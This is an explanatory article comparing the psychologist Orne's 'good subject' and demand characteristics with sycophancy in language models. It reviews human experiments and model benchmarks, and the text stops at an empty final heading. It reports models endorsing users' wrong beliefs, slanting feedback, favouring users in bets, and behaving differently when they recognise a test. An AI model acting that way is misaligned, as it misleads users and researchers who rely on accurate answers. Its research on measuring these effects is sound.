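# Sycophancy toward inferred user beliefs and the "good subject" of psychology experiments

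## What the good subject and sycophancy are

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Language models are programs that produce text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. In a simple case of sycophancy, a model gives the right date for a battle when a user just asks for it, but endorses a wrong date when the user mentions believing it.

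Psychologists have an older name, the "good subject," for something similar in people. A good subject is a participant who guesses what an experiment should show and tries to help the experimenter by behaving as that guess predicts. This help is a problem because the experimenter wants to know how people respond to a treatment, and the data may instead reflect how they respond to their guesses about it.

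The two ideas overlap because researchers now run psychology experiments on language models, test models for dangerous behaviour, and ask models to analyse data. In each case someone hopes for or expects a particular result, and the model may be able to infer it.

### Orne's good subject

The term "good subject" comes from Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) objected to psychologists' habit, borrowed from physics, of describing an experiment entirely by what the experimenter does to the subject. Unlike a block of metal being heated, a student in a laboratory usually has an opinion about the experiment's purpose, and Orne wanted to know how that opinion affects the student's behavior.

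In Orne's account, anyone who agrees to "take part in an experiment" tacitly agrees to carry out a wide range of requests without asking what they are for. Volunteers come for money or course credit, among other reasons, but Orne thought that students also tend to share the experimenter's respect for science and hope the study will contribute something, so they have a stake in how it turns out. Participants often asked him afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?", and he took them to be asking, in part, whether their behaviour had shown what he was looking for.

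The participant therefore tries to find the experiment's purpose and respond in a way that supports it. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which a participant can work out what the experimenter hopes to show. These include campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room and the instructions. The procedure itself is also a cue, though researchers easily overlook it. For example, someone who fills in the same attitude questionnaire before and after a film will realise that the film was supposed to change their answers.

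Orne thought that people take on the role of the good subject largely without being conscious of it, so he did not regard them as cheating. He suspected that cues have the most effect when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. A participant who becomes fully aware of what the experimenter expects may overcorrect in an effort to be honest, since students also see honesty as part of science, biasing the data in the opposite direction. Cues can affect only participants who perceive them, so psychology undergraduates may see the purpose of a procedure when soldiers do not.

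Orne later broadened the term to cover the expectations people have of one another in any social setting, including therapy. Corneille and Lush adopt this wider sense in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*. The 1962 sense is more useful for a comparison with language models because it ties the cues to a specific hypothesis.

### Experimenter expectancy and the effect of being watched

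Two other sources of error are often given the same name. Experimenter expectancy is the influence of the experimenter's expectation on the results, either through cues the experimenter gives or through how the data are read. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, use "expectancy effect" for the influence through cues, in which the researcher expects a result, unintentionally treats participants in a way that makes it more likely, and so gets it. For example, an interviewer might smile a little sooner at answers that fit the hypothesis. The influence through reading the data can happen without any contact with participants, because a researcher alone with a spreadsheet can resolve every doubtful case in favour of the hypothesis.

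Experimenter expectancy overlaps with demand characteristics. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein et al., 2012) points out that the experimenter's behaviour is one of the main places where participants find out what a good subject would do. But expectancy can also affect participants who have guessed nothing about the hypothesis, for instance when they unconsciously mimic the experimenter's posture or mood. A language model can be in either role. It is in the participant's role when it answers a questionnaire, but when it analyses a researcher's data it does part of the experimenter's job, and any bias towards the hoped-for result enters through its reading of the data.

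People may also change their behaviour because they are being watched. Psychologists often call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies of productivity at a Western Electric factory in the 1920s and early 1930s (critics still dispute what happened there). A worker may speed up because researchers are measuring output, without knowing whether they expect brighter lamps to help. Yet researchers have used "Hawthorne effect" and "demand characteristics" interchangeably, which is one reason McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, found the literature so hard to summarise. They recommend against using "demand characteristics" without specifying which effect is meant. The counterpart of feeling watched in models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is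 probably in a test. This recognition may change an answer, but the model can't infer from it alone which answer the tester hopes for.

### Other roles a participant can take

Some subjects who guess the hypothesis don't try to confirm it. *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments* (Flay, 1972) reviews the roles that the psychologists Weber and Cook distinguished. Besides the good subject, they described the faithful subject, who follows the instructions scrupulously and sets aside any suspicions. Some faithful subjects are merely docile. Others care about science as much as the good subject does, but think they should serve it by answering as though they had guessed nothing. The negativistic subject tries to defeat the hypothesis, perhaps out of resentment at compulsory participation, by giving answers that are useless or that favour another hypothesis.

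The apprehensive subject worries about how the experimenter will judge them as a person. The psychologist Milton Rosenberg, who introduced the idea, thought that participants look for the answers that will win approval, or at least avoid disapproval. Flay argued that apprehension is a motive rather than a role. The roles "good", "faithful" and "negativistic" describe how a participant acts toward the hypothesis, whereas apprehension can lead to quite different behaviour. In a clumsy study of persuasion, an apprehensive participant might keep their position to look independent, or change it to look open-minded. In a study of conformity, an apprehensive subject may well resist where a good subject would conform.

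Flay's distinction is useful because an experimenter sees behaviour and has to infer the motive. In *Positive Self-Presentation*, Christensen reviewed attempts to confirm that people occupy these roles and found conclusive support for none of the four. He proposed that one motive, the wish to present oneself well, explains most of the behaviour attributed to these roles.

Stanley Milgram, known for his experiments on obedience, instead thought that participants mostly do as an authority tells them, without trying much to work out the experiment's purpose.

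### Three conditions for compliance

Rosnow and Rosenthal place these competing motives in a chain of three conditions. Demand characteristics can distort a result only if the participant notices what the experimenter expects, has a motive to comply, and is able to produce the expected behaviour. A participant who never suspects a hypothesis cannot act on it, one who suspects it but does not care will answer as usual, and one whose score is already at the top of the scale cannot raise it. Rosnow and Rosenthal thought the last condition the least important in practice, because few experimenters design studies in which participants are unable to do what the hypothesis predicts.

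Corneille and Lush refine each link. To the noticing link, they add the participant who guesses the hypothesis wrong. A good subject who guesses wrong works against the experimenter while trying to help, and a saboteur who guesses wrong can end up supporting the hypothesis. They also separate knowing the hypothesis from believing that the experimenter holds it. A participant may expect people to walk more slowly after reading about old age because that seems natural, without thinking about what the experimenter hopes to find.

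They describe several ways participants can produce the behaviour. Participants can fake a response, deliberately imagine a feeling and so come to have it, or generate the experience without realising they are doing so, much as a hypnotised person feels an arm go stiff. In the last two cases, participants who comply are not lying when they report "I felt it", although the experimenter's procedure did not cause the feeling in the way the theory supposes.

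### How developers make a chat model

The same three conditions apply to a language model, but what could stand in for a motive depends on how developers build the model, which they do in stages.

In the first stage, developers train a neural network, essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. They run an enormous amount of text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a recipe or of a transcript from a psychology laboratory.

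Developers usually then train the model on example conversations, so that it replies to a question instead of adding further questions. Next, they use preference optimization, which trains the model to produce the answers that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer in comparisons. In the classic version, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. They then adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons. Either way, the training signal is somebody's judgment of an answer, and people may prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth.

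A later stage, reinforcement learning on scored tasks, uses problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The reward need not depend on anyone liking the answer, but it does depend on the scoring rule, which can reward something its designers did not intend. Laboratories mix and repeat these stages in different proportions, so all of them influence the finished chat model.

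### Sycophancy and the inferred belief

The words "at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment" are an important part of the definition of sycophancy, because a model can adapt to a user without being sycophantic. It can explain gravity more simply to a child, and it should change its answer when the user makes a good argument. A model is sycophantic when it changes the substance of its answer even though nothing relevant to the truth has changed. On questions without a right answer, such as how good a poem is, it is sycophantic if its verdict depends on who seems to have written the poem and what that person would like to hear.

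Sycophancy is easiest to study when the user states a belief, such as "I think the answer is B." More often the model has only clues. An inferred belief is a belief or wish that the user has not stated but that the model can guess from the user's wording, identity, history or goals. For example, if someone mentions twenty years as a union organiser and then asks about the minimum wage, most readers would guess that person's view without being told it.

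The term also covers wishes, which can differ from beliefs. A patient who describes a mole in frightened detail may believe that it is cancer and hope that it is not. A model could confirm the fear by matching the belief or give false comfort by matching the wish. Similarly, a researcher who tests a model for deception may expect to find it but hope not to, which makes "the answer the experimenter wants" ambiguous.

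A hypothesis cue is anything in a prompt that suggests which result the experimenter expects or hopes for. It can be a plain statement of the hypothesis, the name of a famous experiment, or a pair of questions whose only difference reveals what is being tested. In a human laboratory, demand characteristics include the room, the experimenter's face, and campus gossip about the study. A model that receives only text gets no cues from a room or a face, but the text it was trained on is a rough equivalent of the gossip.

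### Is an experimenter one more user to agree with?

A model that has learned to agree with the people who write to it may treat an experimenter's prompt like any other message from someone with a view. The tendency that leads it to praise a novel when the author seems hopeful would then also lead it to confirm a hypothesis that the experimenter hopes is true. This is a conjecture, and the comparison with the good subject holds only if three things match.

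First, the model's answer must depend on the hypothesis cue itself, so that it changes when the cue changes and the task stays the same. Many experiments compare two groups, though, and a model given only one group's materials has to infer what the other group saw before it can work out which answer would support the hypothesis.

Something like a motive must also be present, and it must be the same in both settings. For a model, it is safer to describe this as what training rewarded than as what the model wants. If one learned tendency produces agreement with both users and experimenters, training that strengthens or weakens one kind of agreement should generally do the same to the other.

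A good subject shifts towards the result the experimenter seems to expect, and shifts the other way if that expectation reverses. A model that only becomes more cautious when it recognises a test has changed its behaviour but is not a good subject. One that infers the hypothesis and answers as before looks more like the faithful subject, and one that overcorrects looks like Orne's participant leaning over backwards. Complying also requires the ability to produce the expected answer, which a model nearly always has when it only needs to pick a number or write a sentence.

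The analogy is weakest on motive. Orne thought the good subject was motivated by a regard for science, and nothing in a chat model's training requires it to have one. If a model trained by preference optimization resembles any subject in the older literature, it is closer to Rosenberg's apprehensive subject, who acts in the hope of a good evaluation. A model might also treat a cue about the hypothesis as an instruction, which is closer to Milgram's account of obedience, or it might have learned from scored tasks to guess what a test rewards.

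A large model's training text is also likely to include many accounts of the best-known psychology experiments, with their results, whereas a student who takes part in a study of conformity may only vaguely remember a textbook. The model could reproduce the published finding because that is how such accounts usually continue. Its answer would then look exactly like a good subject's, even if the model had no tendency to please anyone.

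## What experiments on people show about the good subject

Orne came to his view of research participants partly because his laboratory couldn't find a task that people who were awake would refuse or soon abandon. He needed one to test whether a hypnotist has more control over a hypnotised person than an ordinary experimenter has over someone who is awake. As Orne describes it, the experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. The volunteers were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a more frustrating version, volunteers picked up a card after each sheet, always with the same instruction to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for several hours, with little sign of hostility.

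These were informal pilot studies with three or four people in each group, and they mainly show obedience to explicit instructions. The volunteers had no hypothesis to confirm, although afterwards they supplied a purpose of their own, such as a test of endurance. Another of Orne's demonstrations has the same limitation. An experimenter asked some acquaintances to do a favour and others to take part in an experiment. When those who agreed were told to do five push-ups, the first group asked "Why?" and the second asked "Where?" Agreeing to be in an experiment evidently makes people very cooperative, but people who follow every instruction might still not slant their answers towards a hypothesis.

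In an earlier experiment of Orne's on hypnosis, the effect he was studying appeared only in people who could state his hypothesis, as one would expect if they were helping him. But he recognised that people may also work out a hypothesis from what they have just done. To find out which came first, the hypothesis or the behaviour, he suggested describing the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asking them what they thought it was meant to prove.

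### The panic button and the lie detector

Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe then varied the cues. Early experiments seemed to show that sensory deprivation, or being cut off from sights and sounds, has serious effects on people. Orne and Scheibe kept the alarming procedures from those experiments but left out the deprivation, as *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes. Ten people went through a health screening and signed a form releasing the experimenter from liability. The experimenter showed them a red button that would get them out at once, told them there was nothing to worry about, and locked them for four hours in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, food and water. The experimenter told ten others that they were controls, and they spent the same four hours without the screening, form or button.

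The researchers compared the groups on 14 measures from tests taken before and after. On 13 of them, the first group showed more of the supposed symptoms of deprivation, as predicted. Six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold. In a test combining all the measures, the probability that chance alone would produce a result this strong was about one in a thousand.

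The panic-button result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Good subjects could have produced it, but a liability form and a panic button may also frighten people, and fear can affect test performance whatever a person thinks the experimenter hopes to find. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, followed the procedure closely, again with ten people in each group, and found no significant difference on any measure. Their participants had positive attitudes towards sensory restriction, which by then had a reputation for being beneficial, so the form and the button may no longer have suggested harm. A study with groups of ten can also easily miss a real effect.

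Orne's 1966 paper also describes a study of lie detection, run with a colleague named Gustafson. Everyone was asked to fool a machine that recorded the skin's electrical response. The experimenters told one group that psychopaths and habitual liars are hard to detect, and told a second group that only stable, mature people can fool the machine. Each person picked a numbered card and then denied having each number in turn. After this round, the experimenter told half the participants that the machine had caught them and half that it had not. People in the first group, who had reason to want to be caught, stopped reacting to their lie in the next round if they were told they had been caught. People in the second group who were told the same thing reacted more strongly, which made them easier to catch. The groups differed in what being caught would reveal about them as people, so this is better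 evidence for the apprehensive subject, who cares about making a good impression, than for the good subject.

### Telling people the hypothesis

A more direct test is to tell people the hypothesis and see whether they help confirm it. In *The Good-Subject Effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) had an accomplice tell 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis before they began. Participants tended to respond in ways that supported it, some more than others. Researchers usually guard against this by asking people afterwards what they knew or suspected, but according to *The Good-Subject Effect*, such questions may not reveal what participants knew beforehand.

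Much larger tests have since had the opposite result. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 people online. In one, participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country was a democracy, which usually lowers support. The other designs concerned tolerance for a white supremacist rally, partisan choice of news, attitudes to people on welfare, and racial bias in hiring. Mummolo and Peterson also told some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find.

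They tested whether this information made the experiment's effects larger, as it should if participants are good subjects. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay, describing the country as a democracy lowered support for an attack by 9 percentage points among people who didn't know the hypothesis and by 10 among people who did. Across all five surveys, giving participants extra information of any kind changed the effects by an average of minus 2 points, with a standard error of 2, which is indistinguishable from no change.

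Mummolo and Peterson checked whether participants had taken the information in by asking them afterwards to pick the study's purpose from a list of six or seven. Among those not told the purpose, 33% chose correctly. In the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by 14 points in the rally experiment and 19 points in the news experiment, so it did change what people believed, though many still missed it. In that news experiment, telling participants that researchers were looking for a preference for outlets friendly to their own party seemed to reduce that preference, from 20 points to 7. A second version did not repeat this result. The preference was 12 points without a cue, 16 when the researchers said they expected it and 10 when they said they expected the opposite. Those differences are in the direction expected of a good subject but are well within the range of chance.

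Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the democracy effect rose from 9 points to 23, and the welfare effect from 55 to 60. Among nearly 8,000 people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference. These participants were also less likely to pick up the hypothesis when the researchers stated it.

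The comparison group may still have contained good subjects who had guessed the hypothesis unaided. To look for them, Mummolo and Peterson used surveys in which each person took part in two experiments. People who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first showed an effect about 6 points larger in the second, with a standard error of 4. Even if that whole difference were due to helpfulness, it would raise a typical effect only from about 18 points to 21. When the researchers subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects from earlier survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

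### Three more attempts online

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, set out to test a way of reducing demand effects but found no such effects. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, another site for paid online work. All had completed more than 500 tasks with approval ratings above 99%, so they had experience satisfying researchers and a reason to keep doing so.

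In the first experiment, participants played the dictator game, dividing a real dollar between themselves and a stranger. In the second, they imagined being a veterinarian who infects animals to develop cures, and decided whether to quit. In the third, they saw images of a politician from their own side for 16 milliseconds at a time, which was unlikely to change anyone's attitudes, and rated before and after how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics. In each experiment, the researchers told one group that they expected or intended the behaviour or feeling to increase, and another that they expected or intended it to decrease. They told the control group nothing about the effect, except in the third experiment, where they said the images would not affect attitudes.

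| What Woodley and colleagues measured | Increase expected | Control | Decrease expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift out of a dollar | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Thought the hypothesis was that warmth would rise | 60% | 31% | 25% |
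| Average change in warmth, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |

The cues changed people's beliefs a great deal but barely affected their behaviour. To combine the experiments, Woodley and colleagues expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. In the dictator game, one standard deviation was 25 cents. On average, a cue to do more raised responses by 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.13, and a cue to do less lowered them by the same amount. They concluded that demand effects in studies like these are unlikely to exceed 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5 cents in the dictator game.

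That limit applies to the average participant, including the many who didn't take in the cue. The cue to give more raised the share of people naming that hypothesis by 43 percentage points and the average gift by 3.4 cents. If it affected only the people whose beliefs it changed, their gifts rose by about 8 cents, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but the effect among people who notice the hypothesis could still be larger than the overall limit.

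Null averages could also result from a mixture of people who help and people who rebel. Woodley and colleagues checked for this in the third experiment, where such a mixture should make changes in warmth more varied. The changes did vary more in the group that expected a decrease, but a further analysis found no separate groups of helpers and rebels.

### Putting bounds on demand

The wording of the cues in the dictator game came from the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth, who proposed in 2018 that researchers measure demand by deliberately creating it. Experimenters can't observe how people would behave with no idea of what the experiment is for, but they can cue one group to give higher answers and another to give lower ones. If these cues are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary experiment, the answer people would give without demand lies between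 the answers of the two groups.

For example, Woodley and colleagues found that people gave an average of 35 cents when told that the researchers expected more and 31 cents when told that they expected less, so the average gift unaffected by demand should be between 31 and 35 cents. If the researchers had also tested whether a photograph of the recipient makes people more generous, and gifts with the photograph had averaged 42 and 38 cents under the same two cues, the photograph's true effect would be between 3 cents (38 minus 35) and 11 cents (42 minus 31). Demand could then explain some of the increase but not all of it.

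The method fails if people react against the cue, because the true answer may then lie outside the bounds. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games understated their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games.

De Quidt and his co-authors found that participants changed their behaviour much more when experimenters asked for a result than when they only said they expected it. Telling participants what the researchers expected had no significant effect in nine of eleven economic games. Telling them "You will do us a favor if you do X" shifted behaviour in every game, by between 0.23 and 1.06 standard deviations. In that case, however, the experimenter is openly asking for the result, so participants can comply without having guessed anything. But a later group of researchers used the same wording in four other economic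 tasks and found small, inconsistent effects.

Woodley and colleagues chose to repeat the dictator game because it was one of the few games in which the milder statement had worked. De Quidt and his co-authors had found that a cue to give more raised gifts by 0.26 standard deviations. In the repeat, the increase was half as large and not statistically significant, although the difference between the two cued groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). A small effect in this game is therefore still quite possible.

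### Are demand effects still underrated?

Woodley and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which Nicholas Coles and two co-authors statistically pooled results from the wider literature. On average, telling participants the hypothesis shifted their responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.30. Most of the participants were students tested in person. The effects were smaller online than in person, and larger when different people received different cues than when the same people received several.

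Corneille and Lush think psychologists still take the problem too lightly, especially in research on subjective experience, where it can affect even honest reports. One of their main examples is the rubber hand illusion. The experimenter strokes a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber one at the same time, and after a few seconds many people feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Lush and colleagues tested 353 students and found that those who responded more readily to hypnotic suggestion reported a stronger illusion. They proposed that suggestion and expectation might fully explain the illusion.

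*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Suggestibility accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. At every level of suggestibility, people felt the illusion more strongly when the strokes were in time with each other than when they were not, and people's expectations made almost no difference. Slater and Ehrsson have long studied such illusions, so they have a stake in the answer, but their point about timing is hard to dismiss. If suggestion were the whole explanation, the least suggestible students should have felt little difference between the two kinds of stroking.

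Corneille and Lush's stronger argument is that there is little evidence from outside online surveys. In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein and Doyen reviewed the method sections in two leading psychology journals and found very little information about anything that might have shaped participants' or experimenters' expectations, so readers of most published experiments cannot judge how strong the cues were. McCambridge and colleagues searched about 3,500 references for studies of demand effects on behaviour outside the laboratory and found seven that qualified. Only one was an experiment, which 78 people completed, and it reported an effect that depended on participants' weight. Two of the others found that students who had worked out the aim of a healthy-eating trial reported similar diets to students who had not.

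The main objection to the large studies that found no effect is that their cues were too obvious. Orne suspected that obvious cues make people try so hard to be honest that they overcorrect, and an experimenter's smile may influence people when a printed sentence does not. Woodley and colleagues reply that they found no overcorrection either, and that their third experiment used a milder cue than the other two. They add that if only barely noticeable cues have an effect, psychologists need a theory of how participants turn such cues into biased answers. That demand is fair, but the evidence still has a gap. The online studies tested people who never met a researcher, mostly on topics where they already had settled views, such as generosity and party loyalty. These studies are much weaker evidence about a nervous student who faces an experimenter across a table and has to judge something ambiguous.

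### Where compliance breaks down

Of the three conditions for compliance, the ability to produce the expected behaviour seems to fail least often. Anyone can give away ten cents more, and the Mechanical Turk workers in the democracy experiment produced the expected result when offered a bonus for it. The bonus had no effect on the Qualtrics participants, but they had often failed to take in the hypothesis, which is a failure to notice rather than an inability to comply. Mummolo and Peterson, however, interpret their results as showing that participants are largely unable to help.

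Two-thirds of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not identify the hypothesis unaided, and many could not do so even after reading it. Yet telling participants the hypothesis changed their behaviour very little, because most of those who noticed it behaved as before. At least online, then, participants most often lack a motive to help. Woodley and colleagues suggest that anonymous participants with little at stake, and no personal contact with the researcher, see little reason to do so. That would also explain why a bonus or a direct request for a favour can change behaviour when stating the hypothesis alone does not, and why effects are larger when people meet the experimenter.

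## How far models' answers move with cues about the user

Language models often change their answers when told what the user thinks, and sometimes a hint is enough. By contrast, people in online experiments barely change their behaviour when told what the researchers expect.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced the basic designs for measuring how far models' answers move with cues about the user. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues put short biographies of invented users before questions about politics and other subjects, and found that models tended to give the answer such a person would probably favour. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants for feedback on texts such as arguments and poems. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Most later experiments also keep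 the question the same, change what the prompt reveals about the user, and compare the answers.

For example, suppose four users ask a sycophantic model whether daily social media use makes teenagers anxious and depressed, and a fair answer is "a little, perhaps, but researchers disagree". One user writes "I'm convinced it does", and the model replies that the evidence is strong. Another asks whether there is anything behind "the latest moral panic", and the model replies that the evidence is weak. A third mentions working for a social media company, and the model dwells on the benefits of keeping in touch with friends. A fourth asks only the question, but the chat history includes weeks of messages about getting a daughter off her phone, and the model opens with a list of warning signs. None of these users has offered any evidence about teenagers in general. Still, a worried parent might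 need a list of warning signs, and it is often hard to distinguish sycophancy from helpfulness when the cue is this indirect.

### A stated opinion

A sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" can make a model give a wrong answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which such sentences led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rates for the seven model families tested ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

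Newer models also differ widely. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions from a difficult academic test and had the user suggest an answer that the model had not chosen. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. In half of these cases the user was right and the model had been wrong, so the figures include correct changes of answer as well as mistaken ones.

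The most systematic study of how users phrase an opinion comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. Reasonable people disagree on the answers, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. GPT-5 also turned each question into ten assertions. Two were plain statements, one for each side. The other eight expressed a belief ("I believe that...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), for or against, and attributed it to "I" or "the user".

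GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, giving 13,200 answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum score of 15.

Whether the user asserted anything mattered much more than how certain the user sounded. Answers to questions scored close to zero. In the study's statistical model, rephrasing a question as a plain statement multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 16. Rephrasing the statement as a belief multiplied the odds by a further 2.4, but rephrasing the belief as a conviction raised them by only about another 10%. Writing "I" instead of "the user" raised them by about 25%.

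Part of the gap between questions and assertions comes from the scoring. A neutral question contains no opinion, so an answer to it can hardly show excessive agreement. The median score overall was also just 1 out of 15, so the typical answer to an assertion was only mildly sycophantic.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. Telling the model to restate an assertion as a question before answering lowered the scores more than telling it to answer "without being sycophantic". The scores fell further when a separate model rewrote the assertion and the answering model received only the question.

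### A bet against a friend

In most of these experiments, agreeing with the user harms nobody else, but in *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026), favouring the user makes the user's friend unfairly lose a bet. The user tells the model that one of them said Everest is the tallest mountain and the other said Kilimanjaro, and the model has to name the winner in one word.

Ben Natan and Tsur used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The user had the correct answer in half the prompts and spoke first in half. A model that favors neither the user nor the other person should name the user as the winner 50% of the time, even if it gets some of the facts wrong.

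| How often the model named the user as the winner | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, spoke first | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| User right, spoke second | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| User wrong, spoke first | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| User wrong, spoke second | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Average | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

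When judging bets between a user and a friend, GPT-4o favoured the user by 3 percentage points and Gemini by 6, while Claude favoured the friend by 7 points and Mistral by 5. Claude denied users the win about 17% of the time when they had won, but awarded it to them only about 3% of the time when they had lost.

This reversal disappeared when there was no bet. In two further experiments, the prompt gave a single answer to a question, and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" Three of the four models said yes significantly more often about the user's answer, and the fourth leaned the same way within the margin of error. (The paper lists Claude in both groups, so it is unclear which model was the fourth.)

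Ben Natan and Tsur call the reversal "moral remorse", meaning that a model overcompensates when favouring the user would hurt someone else. They speculate that it comes from human raters who rewarded fairness. But the bet prompt also shows the model both answers, while the later prompts show only one, so the harm to the friend may not be what caused the reversal.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. Ben Natan and Tsur sent each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical, so the 20,000 replies from each model amount to little more than 400 separate observations. With so few, GPT-4o's lean of 3 points could easily be chance, though Claude's lean of 7 points in the other direction probably isn't.

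Every model in the table was also more likely to side with the user when the user's answer came second. Gemini accepted a wrong answer from the user about twice as often in that position. When the bet was between two of the user's friends and the user had no stake, Gemini and Mistral still named the second friend too often, by 7 and 3 points. Many sycophancy tests put the user's opinion at the end of the prompt, so some of the agreement they find may be a preference for whatever came last.

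### Wording that implies a belief

Users often reveal a belief without stating it, as when someone asks why a treatment works instead of whether it does. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely models follow such implied beliefs. They had two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write 32 prompts for each of 349 claims about the world, some sounding sceptical, some neutral and some convinced. They removed the few prompts that contained new evidence, so that a change in the answer would reflect only the user's attitude.

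The same two models then read each prompt and each reply separately and estimated how probable the writer seemed to think the claim was. Specifically, they judged what the writer would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted a line:

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v)

Here v is the probability the user seems to give the claim, and c is the probability the model's reply expresses. Logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant α accounts for some claims being more plausible than others, and the slope β measures how much the reply shifts with the user's apparent belief. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A model that ignores the user's attitude scores 0, and one that fully matches shifts in it scores 100.

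For example, if a model with a score of 28 would otherwise put a claim at 50%, it will express a probability of about 40% to a user who seems to think the claim 20% likely, and about 60% to one who seems to think it 80% likely. With a score of 70, those probabilities will be about 27% and 73%.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models and calculated separate scores for conversations, in which the user wants an answer, and for instructions, in which the user sets a task. These are some of the results for the developers' flagship models in August 2026:

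| Model (developer) | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which an accurate belief clearly mattered, because it would be unfair to call a model sycophantic for writing one side of a school debate on request. In one such task, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk" and asks for a report in favour of discharge. A model can do such a task and still correct the premise. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated one. The higher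 scores matter for research because researchers usually give models tasks instead of asking for their opinions.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of their scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as most differences between flagship models. Changing the judge also shifted the instruction scores by 6 to 34 points. *SWAY* (2026) proposes a way to measure, without a judge model, how wording that signals commitment affects agreement.

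### A description of the user

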